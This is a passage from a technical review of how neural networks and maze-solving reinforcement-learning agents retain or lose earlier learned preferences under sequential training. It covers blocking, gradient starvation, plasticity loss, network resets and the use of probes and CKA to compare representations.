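The version without memory of earlier stages does much worse than the full model. The gap probably understates the importance of memory, since many of the 298 agents had only one stage and so had no earlier training to forget. The last column is stronger evidence for retention, because the model had no data from two-stage agents from which it could have learned the pattern. It learned how strongly each feature responds to training on single goals, and from that correctly predicted that old preferences would largely persist.

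The version that ignores order fits nearly as well as the full model. Brown and Young cross-validated both, holding out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, and the losses were 0.1554 without order and 0.1532 for the full model, a difference smaller than the standard error of either. The data are therefore strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but only weak evidence that training projects the weights onto one hyperplane after another. In the simple example, training on red diamonds and red crosses together would give red 1.33 and the two shapes 0.67 each, instead of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These differences are modest, and there would be none if the goals shared no feature. The full model has a clearer lead in the last column, where its parameters cannot adjust to two-stage agents. Brown and Young accept that order explains little of the variation and that their model may not fully capture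 its effects.

The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Fitting scores directly to each agent, rather than predicting them from its training, gives a loss of 0.1247 if each object's score must be such a sum and 0.0921 if every object can have its own score. Agents therefore respond to some combinations of features in ways that a sum cannot describe. For example, an agent's attraction to blue diamonds may not equal its attraction to blue plus its attraction to diamonds.

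The latent variables describe choices, so there is no reason to expect ten neurons that match them. Many different sets of latent variables give exactly the same predictions, because adjusting S can offset a rotation of w. Brown and Young removed this freedom by setting every entry of S below the diagonal to zero, which is a convenient convention, not a finding about the network. The predictions also hardly change when the model has eight latent variables instead of ten. The model could fit a network with a separate pathway for each goal as well as it fits one with a shared representation.

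The good fit is also limited evidence about the cause. The model assumes by definition that training moves preferences only along a direction set by the current goal. The fit shows that the agents behave as if this were true, but it does not show that the gradients in the 4.8 million weights leave the response to blue unchanged. The gradients might change that response constantly in ways that cancel out.

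### Blocking

Brown and Young took their inspiration from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of animal learning from 1972. In that model, each cue i has a strength V_i, which measures how strongly the animal associates the cue with an outcome such as food or a shock. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − ΣV)

Here α_i is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of the cues present. Animals learn from the difference between what happened and what all the cues together led them to expect.

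*Blocking* follows from the formula. Suppose an animal first learns that a tone predicts a shock, and then repeatedly experiences the tone and a light together before the same shock. The tone already predicts the shock, so λ − ΣV is close to zero and the light gains almost no strength. The animal later shows little fear of the light alone.

In the maze, red plays the role of the tone and cross plays the role of the light. Blocking is only partial in the worked example because the first goal was a red diamond, and red carried only half of its value. If red alone had carried the full value of 2, cross would have gained nothing.

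The formula also predicts *overshadowing*, where a noticeable cue gains most of the learned strength when it appears with a weaker one. In the fitted maze model, when an agent starts from zero weights and trains on black crosses, 87% of the value it learns for them comes from their shape. This is consistent with the agents' weak response to black.

Blocking explains why new features are weak, but another part of the theory explains why old ones survive. Only cues present on a trial change in strength, so a tone keeps its strength when it is absent. It loses strength when it occurs repeatedly without the shock, which is called extinction. The red-cross stage is like leaving the tone out, whereas a stage with useless blue objects would be like extinction.

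### Gradient starvation

A similar effect occurs in classifier networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory for cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

With this loss, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. When the network is undecided between two classes, this probability is 0.5. Once an easily learned feature has pushed the score for the right answer to 4, it falls to 0.018. Any other feature in that example then receives about 1/28 of the learning signal it would have received at the start.

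Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with points on a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, separating the two classes required a curved boundary, and the network used both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap so that horizontal position alone was enough to separate the classes. The network now ignored vertical position. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not change this.

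They also proved a version of the result for networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their weights. When two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

Another experiment shows that a network can learn a neglected feature without losing the dominant one. Pezeshki and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour usually matched the right answer in training and usually contradicted it in testing. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% in testing, because it relied on colour. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that learning stops. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on the images without colour. When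 they removed the digits and left only the colour, both the ordinary network and the improved one answered correctly 9.4% of the time. The improved network had still learned the misleading colour rule, but it had also learned the digits' shapes, which usually determined its answers when both were present. The researchers used the test images to choose their settings, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

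In the maze, starvation could explain why an agent that pursues red learns little about crosses. As the agent succeeds more often, the differences between expected and actual reward shrink, and so do the updates. Starvation does not explain why the agent stays attracted to blue after the goal switches from blue diamonds to red crosses. Blue doesn't help the agent reach the new goal, so it can't be reducing the updates that would teach the agent about crosses. By analogy with the digits, a method that helped agents learn crosses more fully might leave their older preferences intact.

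### Sequential training in linear models

Researchers have worked out more exactly when a second task disturbs the first in linear models. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied models with more weights than they need, so that many different weight settings solve each task perfectly. Gradient descent then finds the setting closest to where it started. For a task with a single example x and correct answer y, the result is

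w_new = w_old + [(y − x · w_old) / (x · x)] x

Substituting Sᵀφ for x and 1/τ for y turns this into Brown and Young's formula. Their model of goal learning is therefore a special case of linear regression on a series of one-example tasks. The same update appears in the Kaczmarz method, which solves a large system of equations by satisfying one at a time.

Evron and colleagues proved that the second of two tasks leaves performance on the first intact, whatever the correct answers are, exactly when every angle between the tasks' inputs is either 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the second task changes only directions that the first does not use. At 0 degrees, both tasks place the same demands on the weights. For intermediate angles, forgetting after a single pass through both tasks is at most

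½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

which is largest at 45 degrees. The researchers note that experiments with neural networks had found a similar pattern, with little forgetting for very similar or very different tasks.

In the simple maze example, blue diamonds and red crosses are at 90 degrees, so the value of a blue diamond doesn't change. With the fitted similarities they are at about 96 degrees, so a blue diamond keeps most of its old value, but not quite all. Red diamonds and red crosses are at 60 degrees in the simple example, so the theory predicts a disturbance, and the value of a red diamond does change. It rises from 2 to 2.5 because red gets stronger. Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the squared difference from the correct answer, so this rise counts as forgetting, even though a test of preferences would count it as strengthening. Theorems about forgetting in regression therefore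 don't directly show whether an agent still wants something.

The theory also limits what two-stage experiments can show, because a preference that survives one change of goal might still disappear over a long training pipeline that never returns to the original goal. Evron and colleagues constructed long series of tasks, each similar to the one before, that eventually made a linear model forget almost everything it had learned, even though a single set of weights could have solved every task. When the tasks are repeated in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero.

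### What changes in deeper networks

Linear models have a separate weight for each input, whereas deeper networks send different inputs through the same later weights. In the smallest case, each feature has its own detection weight b, and a single weight a passes every detection on to the output. The responses to blue and red are then a · b_blue and a · b_red. Training on red never changes b_blue, but it does change a, so the response to blue changes too.

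Suppose that after the first stage a and b_blue are 1 and b_red is almost 0. If the second stage trains the response to red up to 1, small gradient steps bring a to about 1.27 and b_red to about 0.79. The response to blue rises by 27%, although no blue object was present. If instead all three weights start at 1 and the second stage trains the agent to ignore red, both a and b_red shrink towards zero, and so does the response to blue.

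The maze experiments resemble the case where the attraction to blue grows, because the agent has to approach an object in both stages. A second stage that rewarded staying still might therefore weaken that attraction, even if the agent saw nothing blue during that stage. This prediction comes from a network with three weights, but it suggests why training on a related goal can weaken old preferences less than training on an unrelated task.

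Researchers often study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, because their training equations have exact solutions. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives such solutions for two-layer networks under a range of starting conditions. These range from conditions that lead to *lazy* learning, where the internal features barely change, to those that lead to *rich* learning, where they change substantially. Later tasks could overwrite earlier knowledge anywhere in this range, so keeping the internal features nearly fixed does not guarantee retention.

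The paper also examines reversal learning, where the network must learn the opposite of an earlier relationship. If the two layers start with weights of equal scale, the network loses the old response but has great difficulty learning its opposite. In the example with a single feature, a · b must change from 1 to −1. When a and b are equal, gradient descent shrinks both towards zero, where neither has a gradient. If they differ in size, one can change sign while the other is still large, and learning succeeds. The network's starting weights can thus limit what it learns later, even when the new task provides a clear signal.

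The projection picture extends to many deep nonlinear networks, though with weaker guarantees. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all their weights scale together, including standard ReLU networks without bias terms. Training includes a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. As the penalty's strength approaches zero, each stage moves the network to a setting of the weights that classifies the new task with a fixed margin and is as near as possible to the previous setting. In a linear model, the settings that solve a task form a convex region, one with no dents or gaps. In a deeper network the region can be irregular, and there may be several equally near settings that lead to different behaviour later.

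Schliserman and colleagues constructed an example of permanent forgetting with four weights and two tasks. Each task has one example with two inputs. The first input is weak but has the same sign in both tasks, while the second is strong but has opposite signs. Relying heavily on the weak input would solve both tasks. When training starts from zero, however, the nearest solution to the current task always uses the strong input. As the tasks alternate, the model switches forever between treating the strong input as positive evidence and as negative evidence, and the weights on the weak input stay at zero. A linear model trained alternately on the same tasks would gradually find the solution to both.

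This failure depends on the two tasks requiring opposite responses to the same strong input. Blue diamonds and red crosses do not conflict in this way, because an agent can pursue both. Schliserman and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently smooth network converges to a solution for all its tasks if it starts close enough to such a solution and keeps revisiting the tasks. An agent that already walks to blue diamonds may be fairly close to weights that would also take it to red crosses. However, PPO does not penalize moving away from an earlier stage's weights, so neither theorem applies directly to the maze agents.

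### Weight decay

*Weight decay* can remove a feature that the current task does not use. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and only weights that the current task keeps reinforcing hold their size. The analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues includes such a penalty. In their approximately linear network, the best weights for the penalised loss are a weighted sum of contributions from the current training examples. The sum has no component along a direction that appears in none of those examples, so whatever an earlier stage stored there should eventually vanish.

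How quickly weight decay removes an unused weight depends on the training settings. Brown and Young's agents trained for 3 million steps per stage, in batches of 64 with ten passes over the data, or about 469,000 updates per stage, at a learning rate η of 0.0001. Under the common form of weight decay that multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, an unused weight would keep 63% of its size after one stage if the decay coefficient λ were 0.01, and less than 1% if it were 0.1. Adding the penalty to the loss instead could remove unused weights much sooner with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge small gradients.

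Brown and Young list no weight decay among their training settings. The agents trained without distractors therefore had no useless blue objects to discourage them from pursuing blue, and no weight decay to gradually weaken the preference. Retraining them with weight decay would help distinguish two of the explanations. If the preference for blue survives only because nothing corrects it, it should fade during the red-cross stage. If the network reuses the same weights to reach red crosses, training on the new reward should counteract the decay of those weights, and the preference should persist.

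## Experiments that reset or replace the network

An agent's history can affect later learning through its weights or through its data, since its habits determine what it experiences next. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the data, or the behaviour, and replacing the network with a randomly initialised one. If the new network learns better from the same data, the old weights were hindering learning.

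### Altered images, then clean ones

The most detailed experiments of this kind are by Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started with image classification, where a network's behaviour can't change its data. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. For the first 1,000 epochs, the researchers altered the training data in one of three ways:

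- **Dataset size:** The network started with a small fraction of the images and received more after each epoch. It saw the available images repeatedly, so the number of updates per epoch stayed the same.
- **Wrong labels:** Every image started with a random incorrect label, and the researchers corrected a fixed number of labels after each epoch.
- **Noisy labels:** This worked in the same way, except that the labels still awaiting correction changed at random every epoch.

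For the remaining 1,500 epochs, every network trained on all the images with correct labels. The final error rates were:

| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Dataset size | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks learned to classify the training images almost perfectly. But the network that started with few examples made 58% more errors on new images than the one that had the full set throughout. Test accuracy had levelled off by then, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

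The early training had a lasting effect even though every image from the first 1,000 epochs was still in the data for the last 1,500. In the mazes, by contrast, blue objects disappear when the goal changes. The networks also trained with weak weight decay. If each batch held 128 images, an unused weight would have kept about 40% of its size through the clean epochs.

Igl and colleagues then trained new networks for 1,000 epochs to reproduce the old networks' answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The new networks reached the same test accuracy as a network trained only on unaltered data. Because the old networks' answers were about 99.8% correct, training on them was close to starting again with the true labels. The result still shows that the answers were good enough to learn from and that the harm came from the old networks' weights.

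### The legacy feature hypothesis

To explain these results, Igl and colleagues proposed the *legacy feature hypothesis*, which is that networks tend to reuse features they learned earlier if those features are relevant enough to the new data, even if they are not optimal for it. Old features have an advantage because they are already available, while new ones have to be learned from scratch. Old features can also leave little error to drive the learning of better ones, as in gradient starvation.

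If the hypothesis is right, partly useful features should do the most harm, because a network would not learn useless features and ideal ones would do no damage. The researchers tested this by training networks for 700 epochs on data in which a fixed fraction was unaltered, then for 800 epochs on the clean data. They varied the fraction to control how useful the early features were.

After each phase, they froze every layer except the last and trained a new linear classifier on the clean data, which is effectively a probe. Its accuracy after the first phase measures how useful the old features are for the new task, and its accuracy after the second measures how good the final features are. When the first accuracy was about 30%, the final network did nearly as well as one trained only on clean data, but when it was about 60%, final accuracy dropped markedly.

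Igl and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out reduced flexibility, for example from dead neurons, as the main cause, because a network that had simply become worse at learning should also have struggled after the least useful early training. A network trained on labels that change at random every epoch may have little to unlearn, since it can't learn much from them. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, however, because the dip also appears with fixed wrong labels, which a network can memorise.

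The hypothesis also predicts that networks with partly useful old features will rely on more features, because each one generalises less well. The researchers split the final activations for 10,000 test images into independent directions and measured how much the activations varied along each. Networks that had started with partly useful features did spread their activations over more directions than the others.

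### Iterated Relearning

In reinforcement learning, discarding the network and retraining it on the final data isn't practical. The agent collects its own data, and current algorithms need data close to what their own policy would produce. Igl and colleagues therefore developed *Iterated Relearning* (ITER), which replaces the network but keeps most of its behaviour:

1. Train an agent in the usual way, in this case with PPO.
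2. Create a student network with random weights.
3. Train the student to reproduce the current agent's outputs on that agent's own experience. This is called distillation, and the current agent is the teacher.
4. Discard the teacher, continue training the student by reinforcement learning, and repeat from step 2.

The student's loss in step 3 is

L = α_π · KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) + α_V · (V_teacher − V_student)² + L_RL

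The first term penalises differences between the two networks' action probabilities, and the second penalises differences between their predictions of future reward. L_RL stands for the ordinary reinforcement-learning losses. The weights α_π and α_V fall to zero during distillation, so the student's training gradually shifts from imitating the teacher to maximising reward. Performance was worse without L_RL. In most experiments, the student trained on the same batches as the teacher, so it needed no extra experience.

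The researchers tested ITER in Multiroom, a grid world in which an agent passes through one to four connected rooms to reach a goal. The agent's network had three convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, similar to a smaller version of Brown and Young's. Over 12 random seeds, agents trained with ITER earned more reward than those trained with PPO alone, especially in layouts with more rooms. Agents probably learn these harder layouts later in training, when their early features have had more time to become a hindrance.

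They also tested ITER in six games from ProcGen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. ITER improved average test scores for both PPO and a method with an added regulariser, even though all the agents trained with weight decay. In Climber, it raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the student had learned the same behaviour from better features. The researchers chose games in which ordinary agents did noticeably worse on new levels than on training levels, so the average gain comes from games with room for improvement.

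Some of that gain may come from distillation itself. Earlier work cited by Igl and colleagues found that students can outperform teachers of the same design even when the data doesn't change. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) distilled PPO agents into new networks once, after training. This slightly narrowed the performance gap between training and test levels in most ProcGen games, but results were mixed in games where the gap was large. Her agents didn't continue learning after distillation, so this was a weaker treatment than ITER.

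### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme effect of early training. The paper defines the *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages the rest of learning. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them for 100,000 updates before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience.

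Bad data could have caused that failure, since an agent that acts badly may never collect examples of success. To test this, the researchers used an agent that learned poorly because it made nine updates for every step it took. They gave its stored experience to a network with random weights and the same training settings. The new agent's scores rose quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent's data were therefore good enough, but its network had lost the ability to learn from them.

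The remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. On a benchmark of 26 Atari video games, resets raised the interquartile mean score, the average of the middle half of results, from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated robots, they raised it from 501 to 656 for agents that received measurements of the robot's state, and from 569 to 762 for agents that received images. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. They made no meaningful difference on easy tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, where the agent succeeded without them.

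Nikishin and colleagues also tested where the harmful history was stored. Resetting the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, had almost no effect. Deleting the stored experience at each reset made agents much worse. In the Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, so the earlier layers held features worth keeping. For the robots that learned from state measurements, they could reset the entire network.

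The primacy bias comes partly from reusing old data. Agents in these experiments stored their past experience and trained on it repeatedly, which gave their earliest experiences the most influence. PPO keeps no such store, so Brown and Young's agents were no longer training on blue diamonds while they learned to reach red crosses.

### Dormant neurons

An inability to learn from good data suggests that part of the network has stopped working. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for neurons that had become almost inactive. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activation with the average for its layer:

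s_i = mean |h_i(x)| / layer average of mean |h_k(x)|

Here h_i(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x, and each mean is over a chosen set of inputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold τ.

In DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. The researchers suspected that this was because DQN calculates its training targets partly from its own changing predictions. To test this, they trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images. The number of dormant neurons fell while the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. An agent that trained on a fixed set of game recordings still accumulated dormant neurons, but the number fell when the researchers also fixed the targets. Changes in what the network has to predict therefore seem to matter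 more than changes in what it sees.

Dormant neurons also appear to make learning harder. When the researchers trained a network with many dormant neurons to match a better agent, its performance got worse over time, while a network with random weights kept improving. Their method, *ReDo*, gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If τ is zero, this doesn't change the network's output. ReDo reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved scores.

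ReDo leaves active neurons alone, so the improvement can't have come from removing old features that the new task was reusing. This makes it better evidence for reduced plasticity than an improvement after a full reset, which both removes old features and restores unused neurons.

The same measure could be misleading in the maze. A neuron that responded only to blue objects would score zero in mazes containing only red crosses and so count as dormant, even though it might later send the agent towards a blue ring. Recycling it would erase part of the old preference. Sokar and colleagues could delete dormant neurons without affecting performance, but they measured performance on the task the agent was learning, not on objects from an earlier task.

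### Loss of plasticity

Dormant neurons are one possible sign of a more general problem, loss of plasticity. According to *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a network has lost plasticity when it can no longer learn new information as well as an untrained network of the same design. The paper distinguishes this from forgetting, since a network can remain good at old tasks while getting worse at learning new ones.

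*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated a severe loss of plasticity across thousands of successive tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its remedy, *continual backpropagation*, is ordinary gradient descent that also continually gives selected units new random weights. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) lists reports of lost plasticity in feedforward, convolutional, residual and transformer networks, including work published by Dohare and colleagues in 2024. The loss tends to begin earlier in smaller networks. Brown and Young's agents had at most two goals, and the 2026 paper notes that even an earlier experiment with eight tasks may have been too short to observe the onset reliably.

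The size of their network is another reason to doubt that they lost much plasticity. Lyle trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using thirty arbitrary sets of target outputs in turn. Small networks got worse at fitting each new set, while networks with about a million weights got better, apparently helped by their earlier training. The maze network is larger still, although it trains on an endless supply of new mazes rather than 1,000 fixed images. Lyle also found that Atari agents got worse at fitting arbitrary targets as training progressed, so a large network doesn't guarantee that plasticity is preserved.

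*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. The maze agents' goal changes all at once, which is the less favourable case.

According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, which makes it hard to determine directly whether a network has lost plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several candidates. Some concern reduced capacity, such as dormant neurons or activations that vary in too few directions. Others concern optimisation, such as a loss that changes so sharply with the weights that training becomes difficult. The review also separates a declining ability to fit the training data from a declining ability to generalise. It places the work of Igl and colleagues, whose networks could still fit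 the new training images almost perfectly, in the second group.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that networks keep poor early features because later updates are too small, relative to the weights, to replace them. They call this relative size the effective learning rate. If scaling up all of a network's weights by the same factor doesn't change its output, doubling the weights halves this rate under Adam and cuts it to a quarter under plain gradient descent. Weights often grow during training, so the features become harder to change.

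In one experiment, researchers trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. They kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again when the data changed. Final test accuracy was the same whatever fraction the network had started with, even though no weights were reset. Networks that started with less data could have more dead units without a large drop in test accuracy, so dead units were not a reliable sign of such a drop.

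Raising the learning rate was less reliable in reinforcement learning. It improved Atari scores when agents made many updates per step, but it could make training unstable. With fewer updates per step, agents usually reached about the same final score no matter how many times the rate rose.

These results make it harder to separate reuse from reduced plasticity. A network may keep using an old feature both because the feature helps and because its updates have become too small to build a better one. Lyle and colleagues succeeded by changing the size of the updates, which supports the second reason but doesn't show that the old features were useless.

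### Reuse or reduced plasticity

A successful reset shows that the cause is in the weights, but it is compatible with all three explanations of retention. Suppose a new network learned to copy the blue-seeking agent's moves in mazes that contained only red crosses. It would probably not pursue blue, because its training would have taught it nothing about blue objects. This would be true whether the old network had kept its preference through reuse, reduced plasticity or a lack of corrective pressure. In *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl notes a related condition for ITER, that the teacher's experience must be varied enough to prepare the student for what it will meet later.

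Most of these studies also change the data but not the goal. A network trained on photographs still has to identify what they show after researchers correct the labels, and an agent in Multiroom has the same goal throughout. *Reset & Distill* (2024) is closer to the maze example because its agents learn a series of different robot tasks. Continuing to train the same network could make a new task harder to learn, and how much harder depended on the order of the tasks and the algorithm. An agent can have trouble learning a new task and also forget old ones, so the method resets the network that learns each new task and distills what it learns into a second network to prevent forgetting.

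Reduced plasticity alone therefore doesn't explain why an old preference survives. It could help explain why agents learn a weak preference for crosses, but it isn't necessary for that. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, and Brown and Young's mathematical model produces the weak preference without a loss of plasticity.

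The legacy feature hypothesis fits an agent whose goal changes from red diamonds to red crosses, because red is relevant to both goals. But the attraction to blue also persisted, even though blue is irrelevant to finding a red cross. If reuse explains that attraction, the reused feature must be something more general than the colour.

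## Probing whether old and new goals share a representation

One such general feature might be a signal for "object over there". If the blue-seeking agent relies on it, blue diamonds and red crosses should change its activations along the same directions. If the agent instead has a separate pathway for each object, the directions should differ. Researchers can test this by recording the agent's activations at the end of each training stage.

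### What to measure

The simplest approach is to fit a probe for blue at the end of the blue-diamond stage and a new one at the end of the red-cross stage, using the same pictures. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the layer still carries information about blue. But a new probe adapts to any rearrangement of the units, so it can't show whether the network still encodes blue in the same way.

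To test whether the representation has changed, a researcher can apply the old probe to the new activations without refitting it. If the old probe fails but a probe trained on the new activations succeeds, the information is still present but encoded along different directions. Later layers will also process the new activations incorrectly unless their weights have changed to match.

Both probes track one feature over time, but testing whether two goals share a representation requires comparing them within a single network. Adding, moving or removing a blue diamond shifts the activations along certain directions, which span a subspace. Making the same changes to a red cross gives a second subspace. The more the two subspaces overlap, the more of their representation the goals share.

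### Two measures of similarity

*Principal angles* measure the overlap between subspaces. If each subspace is a single direction, a or b, there is one angle:

cos θ = |a · b| / (|a| |b|)

Suppose that adding a blue diamond changes three units by (2, 1, 0) and adding a red cross changes them by (1, 2, 0). The cosine of the angle between these two changes is 4/5, so the angle is about 37 degrees and the overlap is large. If the red cross changed the units by (0, 0, 3) instead, the angle would be 90 degrees and there would be no overlap.

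Larger subspaces have several principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. Suppose a layer has four units and encodes an object's position along (1, 0, 0, 0), blue along (0, 1, 0, 0) and red along (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The blue-diamond subspace contains the position and blue directions, and the red-cross subspace contains the position and red directions. The principal angles are 0 degrees, because position is fully shared, and 53 degrees, because the colour directions overlap only partly.

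*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same pictures, such as those from before and after a training stage. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical activations and 0 if no unit in one table is correlated with any unit in the other. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find which layers change when a network learns a second task. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, compared those scores with the accuracy of probes. Both papers print the formula with the norms in the denominator squared, but identical activations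 would not then score 1.

CKA and probes can give conflicting results, as a small example shows. Four pictures each show a different combination of a blue or red object on the left or right. Unit 1 outputs 3 for blue and −3 for red, and unit 2 outputs 1 for left and −1 for right. The old probe identifies blue from the sign of unit 1.

| Change during the second stage | CKA | New probe | Old probe |
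|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 shrinks to ±1 and unit 2 grows to ±3 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| The two units swap roles | 1 | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 36, and XᵀY has 12 and 12, so CKA is 288/1312, or 0.22. The score is low even though both probes work perfectly, because CKA gives most weight to the features that make the activations vary most. In the third row, the swap doesn't affect CKA, but the old probe now reads position instead of colour and does no better than chance.

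### Which layers change

In their main experiment, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. The networks first learned to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The two tasks had separate output layers but shared all the earlier layers. In all three network designs tested, CKA stayed high in the layers near the input and fell sharply in those near the output.

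Because CKA can't show whether a change in representation affects performance, the researchers also intervened on the networks directly. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the networks learned it almost as well as without freezing, so the features those layers had learned on the first task were good enough for the second. In another test, they trained the networks on both tasks, then restored some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Restoring the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task much more than restoring the lowest ones.

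The same pattern appeared when the tasks shared an output layer, as the maze agent's goals do. In this experiment, the categories stayed the same but their members changed. For example, "medium mammals" switched from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons. If the maze network follows this pattern, its convolutional filters serve both goals, and most of the change is in the 512-unit layer.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks forgot partly because the second task began with a new output layer whose weights were random. They forgot less when the researchers trained only that layer for up to five epochs before training the rest. The maze agent uses the same outputs for its four moves throughout, so its second stage doesn't have this cause of forgetting.

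How far a network separates two tasks also depends on what the first task required. Networks that had learned only to distinguish two animals, or two objects such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was similar. Other networks first learned to classify two animals and two objects together, then trained on two more animals. These networks forgot the original animals more than the objects. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that the four-class task made the networks represent animals and objects differently, so later training on animals interfered less with objects.

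Their mathematical model makes this precise. It assumes that the second task changes only the final layer's weights and leaves the features g that feed into it fixed. One training step then changes the output for an old picture x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′), where Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The sum is over the new training pictures x′. If the old and new pictures have perpendicular features, Θ is zero and the old output stays the same, however much the final weights change. Θ plays the same role as the similarity table SSᵀ in Brown and Young's model, so one could calculate Θ from the activations of the 512 units and check whether it matches the similarities Brown and Young inferred from choices.

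Comparing agents trained with and without distractors could test whether the explanation from the image experiments also applies to agents. An agent trained without distractors met only one kind of object in its first stage, so it had no need to distinguish a blue diamond from other objects. An agent trained with a distractor did need to, so if the explanation applies, it should represent its old and new goals more separately.

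### Information that outlasts the output

Davari and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and fitted new probes for the first task before and after training on the second. The results for a ResNet were:

| Block of layers | Probe before | Probe after | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
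| 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 6 (nearest the output) | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In block 5 of the ResNet, CKA was only 0.31, but the probe lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. VGG's top block had a higher CKA, 0.66, but its probe lost slightly more accuracy than the ResNet's. The amount a layer changes, as measured by CKA, is therefore a poor guide to how much information it has lost.

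The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Its old output layer works like an old probe on the top block, since it was fitted to the features as they were at the end of the first task. A new probe recovered about 16 of the 22 points lost. Most of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between the features and the old output layer, and only about 6 points reflect information that a linear probe could no longer recover.

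Ramasesh and colleagues found much the same when they fitted a linear classifier to activations from the whole network. A ResNet's accuracy on the first task had dropped from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the classifier brought it back to 75.9%. The same method reached only 42.0% with activations from an untrained network, so the large number of activations alone does not explain the recovery. After forgetting, the classifier relied more on the earlier layers.

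The gap widens over longer sequences of tasks. Davari and colleagues trained a network on ten successive tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new probe still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide preserved more information about the first task, with a probe reaching 70.5%, but its own final accuracy was barely higher, at 21.2%.

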